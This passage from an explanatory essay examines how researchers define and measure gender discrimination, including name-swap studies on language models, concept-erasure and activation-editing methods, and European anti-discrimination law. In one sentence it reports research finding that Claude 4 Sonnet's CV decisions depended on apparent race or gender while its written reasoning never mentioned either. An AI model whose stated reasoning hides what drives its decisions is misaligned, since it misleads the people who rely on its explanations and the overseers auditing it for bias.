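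The argument is much weaker when we change only one file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass. Likewise, 30 of the bank's 100 women have well-paid jobs. If an officer mistakes one of these women for a man, the meaning of gender in society stays the same, and we can sensibly ask whether the decision would change.

Even then, the answer wouldn't settle whether the bank discriminated. Kohler-Hausmann describes discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, one that describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. To apply it, we need a view about what women and men are owed, given how their circumstances differ. That seems right, and it limits what a direct effect can prove, but it doesn't show that the effect is undefined.

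### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid the problem of changing a person's gender by studying how decision-makers perceive it. In a lending decision, the subject of the experiment is then the loan officer rather than the applicant. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic.

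As in the study of prosecutors, an analyst can hold fixed whatever came before that moment, such as the applicant's occupation. But an officer's note that she "seemed unsure" came afterwards, and the officer's view of women may have influenced it, so controlling for the note could hide discrimination. The approach also leaves out how earlier employers affected her career.

Kohler-Hausmann replies that the difficulty arises again when the officer interprets the files, because the same credentials may not mean the same thing to the officer in both. In her example, an employer may value a high-school diploma less on a Black applicant's CV after assuming that the applicant went to a worse school. The employer then sees the two candidates as differing in more than race.

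In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this reply and ask which beliefs are part of perceiving someone's race and which are separate from it. The same question arises for gender. Suppose an officer reads a woman's name and assumes she will soon take parental leave. An experimenter could count this assumption as part of perceiving her as a woman and leave the files unchanged, or could add a line to every file saying that the applicant plans no leave. The name would probably have a smaller effect in the second experiment. Choosing between the two designs requires a judgement about what an officer may fairly assume, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often make this judgement without admitting it.

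They don't conclude that tests of discrimination are impossible. Most people would also call it discrimination if an officer read the same record less favourably under a woman's name, so an experiment that detects this has found what it was designed to find. But the experimenter can't claim to have isolated gender from everything people associate with it.

### Splitting gender into parts

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggest in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016) that researchers treat race as a collection of elements, some of which can change, rather than as one thing. A researcher can show people a racial cue, such as a name, and measure their reaction, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element, such as skin tone. For gender, the elements might include a first name, a style of dress or a career break.

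The importance of each element can vary by place. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), also titled *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, report that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnic category in Haiti, while ethnic category matters more in Guatemala. The slides describe the approach as only a partial solution to the problem of manipulation.

Critics doubt that the elements work separately. Kohler-Hausmann points out that the metaphor assumes each stick has the same effect whatever else is in the bundle. A career break might harm a woman's application because employers take it as a sign that she will put her family first, but they might interpret a man's break differently. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, adds that the approach can't explain why experimenters choose the names they do. They pick names from which an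 employer can infer the applicant's race, so the name acts as a proxy for race and not as a part of it.

### Changing the signal

Weinberger proposes changing the signal a decision-maker uses to identify a person's group, setting it to what it would have been if the person had belonged to the other group. He compares this with testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can label an original as a forgery and see what people offer. The label affects the price only because labels are normally reliable and buyers care about authenticity. Similarly, an employer who rejects "Emily" but would have interviewed "Greg" is presumably reacting to gender, not to the names themselves.

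This has some advantages over studying perceptions. The researcher doesn't need to know which member of a hiring committee first noticed the name. Gender also stays in the causal diagram. It is needed there to explain why the applicant has her qualifications, because this employer's perception of her can't have affected them.

The method works best when the experimenter can change every signal that matters. Weinberger discusses a play in which actors of the opposite gender repeated Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures from a 2016 debate. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't establish that Clinton's gender hadn't hurt her, because people may read the same smile differently on a man. If the actor smiled less to correct for this, the director would have to consider every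 other gesture too. After enough changes, the play would measure how people react to male and female politicians generally, rather than how they would have reacted to Clinton as a man.

Weinberger concludes that causal questions about gender or race make sense in some settings but not in others. He also warns against giving them up altogether, because discrimination law depends on them. Employers can often lawfully reject someone they simply dislike, so the law has to distinguish rejection because of race or sex from rejection for other reasons.

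### An applicant from a women's college

Suppose a woman with a degree from a women's college and a five-year gap in her employment applies for a job. The employer rejects her, and we want to know whether it would have rejected a man.

If an experimenter changes only the name on a woman's application, and she went to a women's college, the employer may take the college for a mistake or decide that the applicant is a woman after all. To make the employer believe the applicant is a man, the experimenter also has to replace the college with a mixed one of similar standing. Whether two colleges have similar standing is a matter of judgement, and some employers may value the women's college for reasons unrelated to gender.

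The five-year gap in the woman's CV is harder to deal with. If it stays in the man's CV, the experiment tests how the employer treats a man who spent five years out of work. Such men are less common, and the employer may suspect illness or repeated failure to find a job, whereas it would have assumed that a woman was raising children. Adding "caring for children" to both CVs removes that difference but makes the man look unusual in another way. Removing the gap gives the man five more years of experience, and the employer may prefer him for that experience, which it would also value in a woman.

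Under the bundle approach, an experimenter would vary the name, the college and the gap independently, which takes eight versions of the CV. This would show how much each matters and whether the gap does more harm under a woman's name. But no comparison between two versions gives *the* effect of gender, and neither does a sum of several comparisons.

The objection shows that there is no single correct counterpart for this woman, but some comparisons are still well defined. For example, we can ask whether this employer would have interviewed her if her CV had listed a man's name and a mixed college, with the same gap, and that question has an answer. Whether it is the right question depends on whether the employer may fairly count the gap against anyone.

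### What happens when only the name changes

In a *correspondence study*, researchers send made-up applications to real employers and choose the name on each at random. Applications with women's and men's names therefore have the same qualifications on average, so a difference in replies must come from the names. Hainmueller, in *Causation and Manipulation II*, gives the effect of names as an example of something researchers can measure even if the effect of gender itself is ill-defined.

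The best-known such study, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2004, concerned race. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. According to Weinberger, the researchers chose the names from birth records, then surveyed people to check which race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because people didn't reliably associate those names with Black Americans, even though they were more common among them.

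The results for gender depend heavily on the job. *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (2023), by Michael Schaerer and colleagues, combined 85 field experiments from 1976 to 2020, covering over 360,000 applications. Employers once favoured men for typically male or mixed jobs, but from 2009 this preference disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed. In typically female jobs, discrimination against men stayed about the same throughout.

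An average gender gap near zero can also hide opposite preferences among employers. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, reports on 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. On average, the companies contacted women and men at similar rates. But some favoured women and others favoured men, so the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

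### Name swaps on language models

Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, which can read thousands of CVs in a day. Three studies from 2025 reached different conclusions.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, by Jiafu An and colleagues | Five models scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs | Higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men; differences of 1 to 3 points in the chance of being hired |
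| *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, by David Rozado | 22 models chose between two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, in 70 professions | Every model favoured women, who won about 57% of the comparisons |
| *Who Gets the Callback?*, by Sugat and Rochana Chaturvedi | Several mid-sized open models chose between an equally qualified woman and man for 332,044 real job adverts | Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs |

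Differences between the studies' tasks explain part of the disagreement. A model choosing between two similar candidates can turn a tiny preference into a consistent one. When Rozado asked for separate scores, women's CVs scored only slightly higher. The models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so a study that always listed the woman first would have exaggerated the preference for women.

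The Chaturvedis told the models only that the candidates were equally qualified, so the models had little information besides gender and the job advert. They recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in female-dominated ones. They may have relied on stereotypes that a detailed CV would have outweighed. The models also differed from one another, and developers may have trained some of them to avoid bias against women, which could have made those models favour women.

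Together, these studies don't support a general claim that language models favour women or men. Companies have released newer models since, and an employer would have to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and job adverts.

### What a name swap misses

The result of a name swap depends on which CVs the experimenter uses. Suppose the bank's approval rates for men and women in the same occupation differ only because of how the officers react to gender. Swapping the names on the women's files would then show the direct effect of 13 points, while swapping them on the men's files would show 16. An experimenter who invented only well-paid applicants would find 20 points, and one who invented only low-paid applicants would find 10.

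A name swap also can't detect gender's influence through the rest of the CV. If the bank approved everyone in a well-paid occupation and nobody else, swapping the names would change no decisions, despite the 30-point gap in approval rates. The same is true of an employer that rejects everyone with a career break. Researchers usually invent applicants with similar, unbroken careers, which leaves out many of the features that act as proxies for gender.

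A name swap can miss even direct discrimination if the CV reveals the applicant's gender in other ways. A language model might infer that an applicant is a woman from her college or a women's sports team, and score her lower under either name. Changing all of these signals together would be a better test. The next section covers another approach, editing the model's internal representation of gender.

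Discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people usually goes unmeasured as well. Dong and Wang distinguish sexism against women from sexism against people who depart from gender norms. Swapping a typical woman's name for a typical man's tests only for the first kind.

### Paired job adverts

Auditors can't use name swaps to study how online platforms choose who sees a job advert, because they can't change the gender of the platforms' users. Comparing the share of women who see different adverts isn't enough either, since a platform may show an advert for lorry drivers mostly to men because more men have the licence.

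In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann ran pairs of adverts at the same time, to the same audience, for jobs that required the same qualifications. The two employers in each pair differed in how many women already worked for them. For example, delivery jobs at Domino's, where nearly all the drivers were men, were paired with delivery jobs at Instacart, where more than half were women. A platform that chose viewers by qualifications alone should have shown both adverts to about the same share of women.

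On Facebook, women made up a larger share of the audience for the job advert from the employer that already had more women. Both jobs required the same qualifications, so qualifications couldn't explain the difference. Imana and colleagues found no such difference on LinkedIn. In 2024 they applied the method to race, pairing adverts for colleges whose students differed in racial make-up, and found that Meta's system delivered those adverts unevenly too.

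Unlike a name swap, this design can detect discrimination through proxies. The two adverts could reach different people whether the platform uses a person's stated gender or predicts their clicks from pages they have visited. The design therefore can't show which of these happened. Women may also have been more likely to click on adverts from Instacart, and a platform that aims for clicks would then show them more of those adverts. That would still leave women less likely to hear about jobs at Domino's that they could do equally well.

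The comparison can miss a bias that affects both adverts equally. If women made up half of the qualified audience but only 20% of the people who saw each advert, the difference between the adverts would be zero. To detect the bias, an auditor would need to know who was qualified and online at the time, and usually only the platform has that information.

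## Removing gender from the other features

A name swap leaves every other sign of gender in a CV, and a model trained on past decisions can learn to use those signs. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, explain that the tool had learned from earlier hiring, in which men were more likely to get the job. Amazon hadn't given the tool the applicants' gender, but the wording of a CV contained clues to it, such as "executed" and "captured", which men were more likely to write.

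Several methods try to remove gender from the other features while keeping the rest of their information. They range from deleting a column to editing a language model's internal workings.

### Deleting the proxies

The simplest method is to delete the features that reveal gender. If the bank in the worked example deleted occupation, its only feature, the gap between women and men would close, but the scores would no longer help predict whom the loan officers would approve. A bank with more features would lose less predictive power, though the remaining features might reveal gender too.

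Deletion is harder with text, because the clues are spread over thousands of words. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They cut the opening sentence of each, which named the person's occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest, as recruitment software might do when searching for candidates. Their simplest model, which records only which words appear, correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it classified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a group of surgeons that was even more male.

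De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and retrained the models. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the gaps between women and men shrank but stayed large in some occupations. The models still tended to do worse for whichever gender was rarer in an occupation. For the simplest model, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

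The edited biographies still revealed gender. A neural network predicted it correctly 68% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so the predictions can't have relied on occupation alone. The most revealing words included "husband", "mother" and "women". A longer list of deletions would have removed those, but so many other words correlated with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it impractical to delete them all.

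Parasurama and Sedoc tested how much gender information deletion can remove from CVs. They had 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight US IT firms, with each applicant's self-reported gender. They paired men's CVs with women's that listed the same degree level and field of study and similar skills and experience, which left 348,000 CVs. They then trained classifiers to guess gender and measured their AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

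| Removed from the CVs | Classifier | AUC for guessing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same | Neural network | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | Neural network | 0.72 |
| Also the next 30,000 | Neural network | 0.54 |

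Removing hobbies made almost no difference. Switching to a neural network that reads words in context more than cancelled the benefit of removing gendered words. It relied on terms such as "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) for women, and "scout", "forklift" and "intramural" for men.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its performance didn't suffer until they had deleted enough terms to lower the AUC for gender to about 0.7. By the time they had hidden gender almost completely, the callback model was useless. A fair amount of the gender information in these CVs was therefore irrelevant to the firms' decisions, but the rest overlapped with information that was relevant.

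Both results need some caution. Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the gender classifier after each round of deletions, and a retrained one might have learned to use the remaining terms. The callbacks were human judgements, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from reproducing bias in those judgements.

### Changing the values instead

A lender can also keep a feature but subtract the part that gender predicts. Suppose it records a well-paid occupation as 1 and a low-paid one as 0, and the average is 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women. Subtracting the group's average from each person's value leaves a *residual*. The lender then fits a model that predicts past approvals from the residuals, which gives a new set of scores.

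| Applicant | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Man, well-paid occupation | +0.4 | 67% |
| Woman, well-paid occupation | +0.7 | 75% |
| Man, low-paid occupation | −0.6 | 42% |
| Woman, low-paid occupation | −0.3 | 49% |

These are the same scores as in the fifth section's attempt at counterfactual fairness, so women and men have equal averages, but a woman scores higher than a man in the same occupation. The bank also has to know each applicant's gender to calculate the residual.

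Worse, each of the four residual values belongs to only one gender. The residuals have zero correlation with gender, so a linear model can't predict gender from them, but a decision tree can treat each value separately. It could therefore identify every applicant's gender and reproduce the officers' full 22-point gap.

Michael Feldman and colleagues, in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), align the whole distributions of a feature for women and men, instead of only the averages. People keep their rank within their own gender, and a woman and a man with the same rank get the same value. In the US figures from the first section, the median full-time woman earned $1,089 a week and the median man $1,326. A lender could record both as earning $1,207.50, halfway between, and do the same at every other rank. Nobody could then infer anything about gender from the adjusted figure. But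 the woman still earns $1,089 and the man $1,326, so the lender would overestimate what she can afford to repay and underestimate what he can.

Aligning features one at a time can also leave information about gender in their combinations. If long hours go with high pay among men but not among women, an applicant's hours and pay together still give a clue to their gender.

### Training with gender, then masking it

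In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) keep the features as they are but change how the model learns to weigh them. They train the model with gender included, so that occupation's weight doesn't include gender's effect. When the model makes decisions, they enter the same gender for everyone. They then shift all the scores by the constant that makes the decisions most accurate. The method is similar to discrimination-free pricing, which averages the predictions for the two genders instead of picking one.

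Ghili and colleagues define fairness by two conditions. People whose other features are the same must get the same decision, whatever their gender. Among people of one gender, the model must not reverse the order in which the most accurate gender-aware model ranks them, because a reversal would suggest that it is using some feature as a stand-in for gender. Ghili and colleagues prove that masking meets both conditions, provided that the other features combine into a ranking in the same way for women and men. That assumption fails if, say, a career break outweighs a high income for women but not for men.

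Masking doesn't equalise average scores: at the bank, men would still average 6 or 9 points more than women, depending on which gender the bank entered for everyone. Ghili and colleagues see an advantage in not aiming for equal averages, because a group sometimes does better than others despite discrimination. Equalising averages would then lower that group's scores, whereas masking would still remove the bias against it.

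### Adversarial training and its cost

*Adversarial training* aims to remove all information about gender that a model could use. One neural network converts an applicant's features into a new set of numbers, called a representation. A second network predicts the outcome from the representation, and a third, the adversary, predicts gender from it. The first network is trained to make the second more accurate and the adversary less accurate. If no model could predict gender from the representation better than chance, any decision based on it would satisfy demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates for women and men. Zhao and Gordon (2019) point out in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the adversary has limited capacity in practice, so the method achieves parity only approximately.

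Zhao and Gordon also proved that complete success has a price. If decisions satisfy demographic parity, then

error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ difference in base rates

A base rate is the share of a group that actually has the favourable outcome. The officers approved 68% of the men and 46% of the women, so the two error rates must add up to at least 22%, and at least one must be 11% or more.

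If a model approves more or fewer people in a group than the officers did, its decisions must differ from theirs for at least as many people as the difference between the two totals. The officers approved 68 of the 100 men and 46 of the 100 women. If a model approves 57% of each group, its decisions differ from theirs for at least 11 men and 11 women. If it approves 68% of each, it could match every decision about men, but its decisions would differ for at least 22 women.

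This limit matters most when the features could otherwise predict the outcome almost perfectly, which the bank's features can't. Approving everyone in a well-paid occupation and nobody else is as accurate as any rule based on occupation and gender, yet its decisions differ from the officers' for 32 men and 40 women, so the error rates for men and women already add up to 0.72. The bank could equalise approval rates at 60% by also approving 30 randomly chosen low-paid women, which would raise the total only to 0.78.

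An error here is a disagreement with the loan officers, so some errors are desirable if the officers were unfair to women. If the model predicted repayment instead, the errors would be loans to people who default and refusals to people who would have repaid. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers a different goal, equal error rates for the two groups, which a perfect predictor can meet even when base rates differ.

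### Linear erasure

Adversarial training requires training the representation from scratch. *Concept erasure* edits existing representations, such as a language model's *embeddings*, which represent a word or text as a list of hundreds of numbers. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed finding the direction that separates male from female words in the embeddings and removing it from the embeddings of other words. Three years later, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this mostly hid the bias rather than removing it. Words stereotyped as male still clustered together, as did words stereotyped as female, so a classifier could tell the two groups apart. Parasurama and Sedoc found much the same with CVs, where treating the embeddings this way lowered the AUC for guessing gender only from 0.68 to 0.67.

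*Iterative null-space projection* trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats both steps on what is left until no linear classifier does better than chance. This often deletes dozens of directions, some of which also hold information unrelated to gender.

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, replaced the repetition with a single formula. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if women and men have the same average embedding. Among the linear edits that achieve this, theirs moves the embeddings the least:

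r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- x is a person's embedding and μ is the average embedding.
- W rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.
- P picks out the direction in which women and men differ on average.
- W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and hours, and across all applicants the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so W has no effect. Men average 3 points more than women on income and 4 points more on hours, so P picks out the combination 0.6 × income + 0.8 × hours. An applicant who is 10 points above average on income and average on hours is 6 points above average on this combination. Removing those 6 points lowers her income score by 3.6 points and her hours score by 4.8.

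Women and men now have the same average on both scores, and the bank didn't need to know the applicant's gender to make the change. But the change makes her hours look shorter than they are, so a model that relied on them would give a worse answer.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, using embeddings from an early language model, BERT. Linear classifiers could no longer predict gender from the edited embeddings better than chance. Without refitting, an occupation model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it classified their occupation correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the model to the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158. The refitted results are more relevant to an employer, which would normally fit its model to the data it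 has.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Women and men can have the same average overall but different averages within each occupation. If occupation is related to gender, a linear edit can't equalise both the overall and the within-occupation averages unless it destroys the linear information about occupation.

The bank's residuals show why. If a well-paid occupation added the same 25.3 points to everyone's score, men would average 7.6 points more than women. Erasure makes the two averages equal, so women must score 7.6 points higher than men in the same occupation. Anyone who knows an applicant's occupation can then infer gender from the score.

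He and colleagues tested this on images rather than CVs. For 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, they treated one attribute as the task label and the other as sensitive. After erasure, the sensitive attribute was still detectable among people with the same task label. The more closely the two attributes were related, the more the usual overall check differed from a check within each label. Their alternative equalises averages only within each label, and on chest X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost. In hiring, such an edit could remove average differences between women and men in the same occupation, but it would deliberately keep the difference that arises because they work in different occupations.

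None of these guarantees covers non-linear models. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can hide a concept from every such model without damaging the rest of the data, unless they know in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports partial success on Llama 2, an older open language model. Its method converts the model's internal state from one gender to the other. New classifiers then recovered the original gender 63.3% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit, and accuracy in predicting a person's profession fell by 6.7 percentage points.

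Three simpler methods also made the model prefer words for the other gender, but classifiers then recovered the original gender more often than before, 89% to 99% of the time. Similarly, in the bank's residuals, a different correction for each gender made gender easier to identify.

### Adjusting one revealing feature

Sharma, whose test looks for values of a feature that reveal a group, also proposes a way to repair features that fail it. For instance, a lender could cap the length of credit history so that very long records no longer give away an applicant's age. To generalise this, Sharma trains a second model that looks at an applicant's other features and calculates a correction to add to the flagged one. It learns to minimise

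M² + λ × (average squared correction)

M is a smoothed version of the largest share of the group in any region of the feature. A smaller λ allows larger corrections, which hide the group better but usually reduce accuracy more. Training requires data on who belongs to the group, but the lender doesn't need that data for new applicants.

On artificial data, the corrections reduced the largest local share by 35% to 72%, and every feature that had failed the test then passed. Features that were both proxies and strong predictors kept 68% to 90% of the AUC they had added to a model. Adding random noise could hide the group equally well, but it reduced accuracy more.

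Sharma's test on real data concerned race. In the Californian census records, people in the category "some other race" originally made up 29% of the region of the education feature that revealed most about race. A moderate λ reduced their share to about 16%, and education kept roughly three-quarters of its contribution to AUC. Even the full contribution was small, since deleting education lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

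One weakness of the method, which these results don't show, is that the lender's model also receives the other features used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could therefore learn the correction and recover the original value. The adjusted column looks less revealing by itself, but the applicant's whole file contains as much information as before, which may be partly why so much of the accuracy survives.

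### Editing gender inside language models

Telling a language model to ignore gender when it screens CVs works in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it often fails in more realistic ones. They gave models CVs with names that suggested different genders and races, along with instructions not to discriminate. When they added details about the company, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones.

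Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 CVs depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models. They ran each model on invented applications and averaged its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it reads, separately for women and men. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a gender direction. As the model read a real CV, they moved every activation to the midpoint between women and men along that direction:

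v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the gender direction and b is the position of the midpoint. They applied the edit at every layer and every word or word fragment, and did the same for race. After the edit, differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Setting the activation's component along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

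The edit also worked on clues that Karvonen and Marks hadn't used to build it. When names were left out, models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college, and the edit, which used a race direction derived from names, largely removed this preference. Most of the detailed results concern race, but Karvonen and Marks report similar, generally smaller biases for gender.

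This is good evidence that names no longer affect the edited models' outputs much. It doesn't show that all information about gender is gone from the activations, or that the models would treat a career break fairly. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions, and an employer can't use the method on a model whose developer keeps its internals private.

Research in 2026 found more clues that survive anonymisation. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 versions of 100 neutral CVs for Singapore, adding languages, hobbies and volunteering that suggested different ethnicities and genders. The 18 language models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender from these details and tended to favour CVs with markers of Chinese and white men. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found gendered wording in German CVs written by every family of language models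 it examined, partly because German grammar marks gender.

The models Tan and colleagues tested favoured men, while those Karvonen and Marks tested favoured women. Hobbies may prompt different associations from names, and the method may matter too. Tan and colleagues asked models both to score CVs and to choose between pairs of them. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that forcing a model to choose can produce a strong apparent bias that comes only from the format and order of the options. The models also differ. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 slightly favoured men, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, a larger preference than in models without that training. An advantage of moving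 activations to the midpoint is that it doesn't require knowing which gender a model favours.

Narrower edits have removed less gender information. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) removed a gender direction from a single layer of a model that interprets images. The share of nurses the model called female fell only to 30%, because other layers and directions also carry gender. Erasing more can impair a model's ordinary use of language. *GKnow* (2026) found that switching off the neurons involved in gender made a model less likely to use personal pronouns, while switching off only those tied to stereotypes didn't change its final predictions.

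### Erase gender, block some paths or correct the decisions

Erasing gender makes the most sense when whoever prepares the data can't control how others will use it. For example, a company that sells embeddings of CVs can't inspect every model its customers train on them. Choosing erasure still means judging which differences between women and men are fair, because equal averages require women to score above men in the same occupation. If the outcome really differs between the sexes, Zhao and Gordon's limit also applies.

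Others want to remove only the unjustified influence of gender. *PopResume* objects that most audits of CV screening report a disparity without showing whether it comes from job qualifications or irrelevant clues. Parasurama and Sedoc's results suggest that an employer could remove many irrelevant clues without losing much. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) changed hiring decisions by adjusting a language model's internal direction for expertise, so an engineer might also try to break the link between gender and perceived expertise inside the model without erasing either. This approach doesn't help with a feature that is both a proxy and a qualification, as years of experience can be.

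Another option is to keep the features and correct the decisions. LinkedIn, for instance, has adjusted its recruiter search results so that the list of candidates has a chosen mix of women and men, which lets the company see directly what the correction achieves. Parasurama and Sedoc recommend combining such constraints with the removal of gendered terms, since neither replaces the other.

However, correcting individual decisions may still leave a large gap between women and men. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reversed every decision in the Adult census data that its tool had flagged as biased. This raised women's rate of favourable decisions from 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the 80% that US auditors often use as a benchmark. Education and working hours, which the tool treated as merit, accounted for the remaining gap.

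Forcing the rates together can have worse effects. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined software that warns college advisers about struggling students. One correction met its fairness target for gender largely by predicting that almost everyone was on track. The software then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%.

For CVs, it seems best to remove names and irrelevant details first, then check how decisions differ between women and men with similar qualifications. Deleting more gender information after that also deletes information about the job, so an employer has to decide which differences it is willing to act on. The bank faces that decision immediately, because occupation is its only feature and no edit can separate what occupation reveals about gender from what it reveals about the applicant's job.

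## When the law treats a proxy as sex discrimination

A bank that keeps occupation in its model may have to defend that choice in court, and how hard this is depends on whether a claimant can show direct or indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as sex. *Indirect discrimination* is applying a neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. In Europe, a bank can justify such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means, but it has almost no such defence against a claim of direct discrimination. If a court treated occupation as equivalent to sex, the bank would lose even if occupation predicted repayment very well.

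### Criteria that European courts equate with sex

An organisation can discriminate directly without recording anyone's sex or meaning any harm. In *Dekker*, the pregnancy case from the second section, an employer refused to hire a pregnant applicant because it was worried about the cost of her leave. The EU's Court of Justice still held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be pregnant.

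Britain's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 1990 in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*. The council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife of the same age did not. The policy treated the sexes differently only between the ages of 60 and 64, but the court still found direct discrimination because everyone who lost out in that age group was a man.

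UK courts now call this an *exact correspondence*. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must be a woman, though it need not disadvantage every woman. Weerts and colleagues point out that this test works well when a criterion copies an openly discriminatory rule, like the old pension ages, and less well when social conditions link the criterion to sex.

The EU's test seems looser. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice considered employers' bans on religious and political symbols. It held that a ban on all visible symbols was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require a head covering. The second ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge, so not everyone it disadvantaged would be religious.

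The Court has drawn the line differently in other cases. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender asked a customer born outside the EU for extra proof of identity, and the Court found no direct discrimination based on ethnic origin. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) concludes that the line is contested and that the Court has not always been consistent.

Weerts and colleagues think most of the cases fit a *but-for* question: would the criterion have applied to this person but for their sex? The man of 61 would have reached pension age if he had been a woman, and a pregnant applicant would not be pregnant if she were a man. On this reading, discrimination is direct only if sex determines whether the criterion applies, at least for some group of people, and a statistical association supports only a claim of indirect discrimination. No court has expressly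 stated this rule. It also relies on imagining a person with a different sex, which some philosophers reject (see the seventh section).

### Direct discrimination by algorithms

Most legal scholars have treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that this view is too narrow, because some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. On their reading of the case law, discrimination can be direct if a decision-maker uses a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected attribute, or if the attribute influences the decision-maker's thinking, even subconsciously.

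The second route is hard to apply to software because judges have no clear test for subconscious bias that an auditor could turn into a measurement. Weerts and colleagues therefore concentrate on the first route, for which they require both proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity here means that the criterion is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic, and proxy use means that the criterion significantly influenced a worse result for the claimant.

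The requirement of use excludes cases where sex is only part of the background. Suppose a women-only gym dismisses a female employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. A man would not have had access to the room, but the gym dismissed her for theft. A UK tribunal reasoned similarly about a woman whose manager dismissed her after their romantic relationship ended, finding that the reason was the break-up, not her sex.

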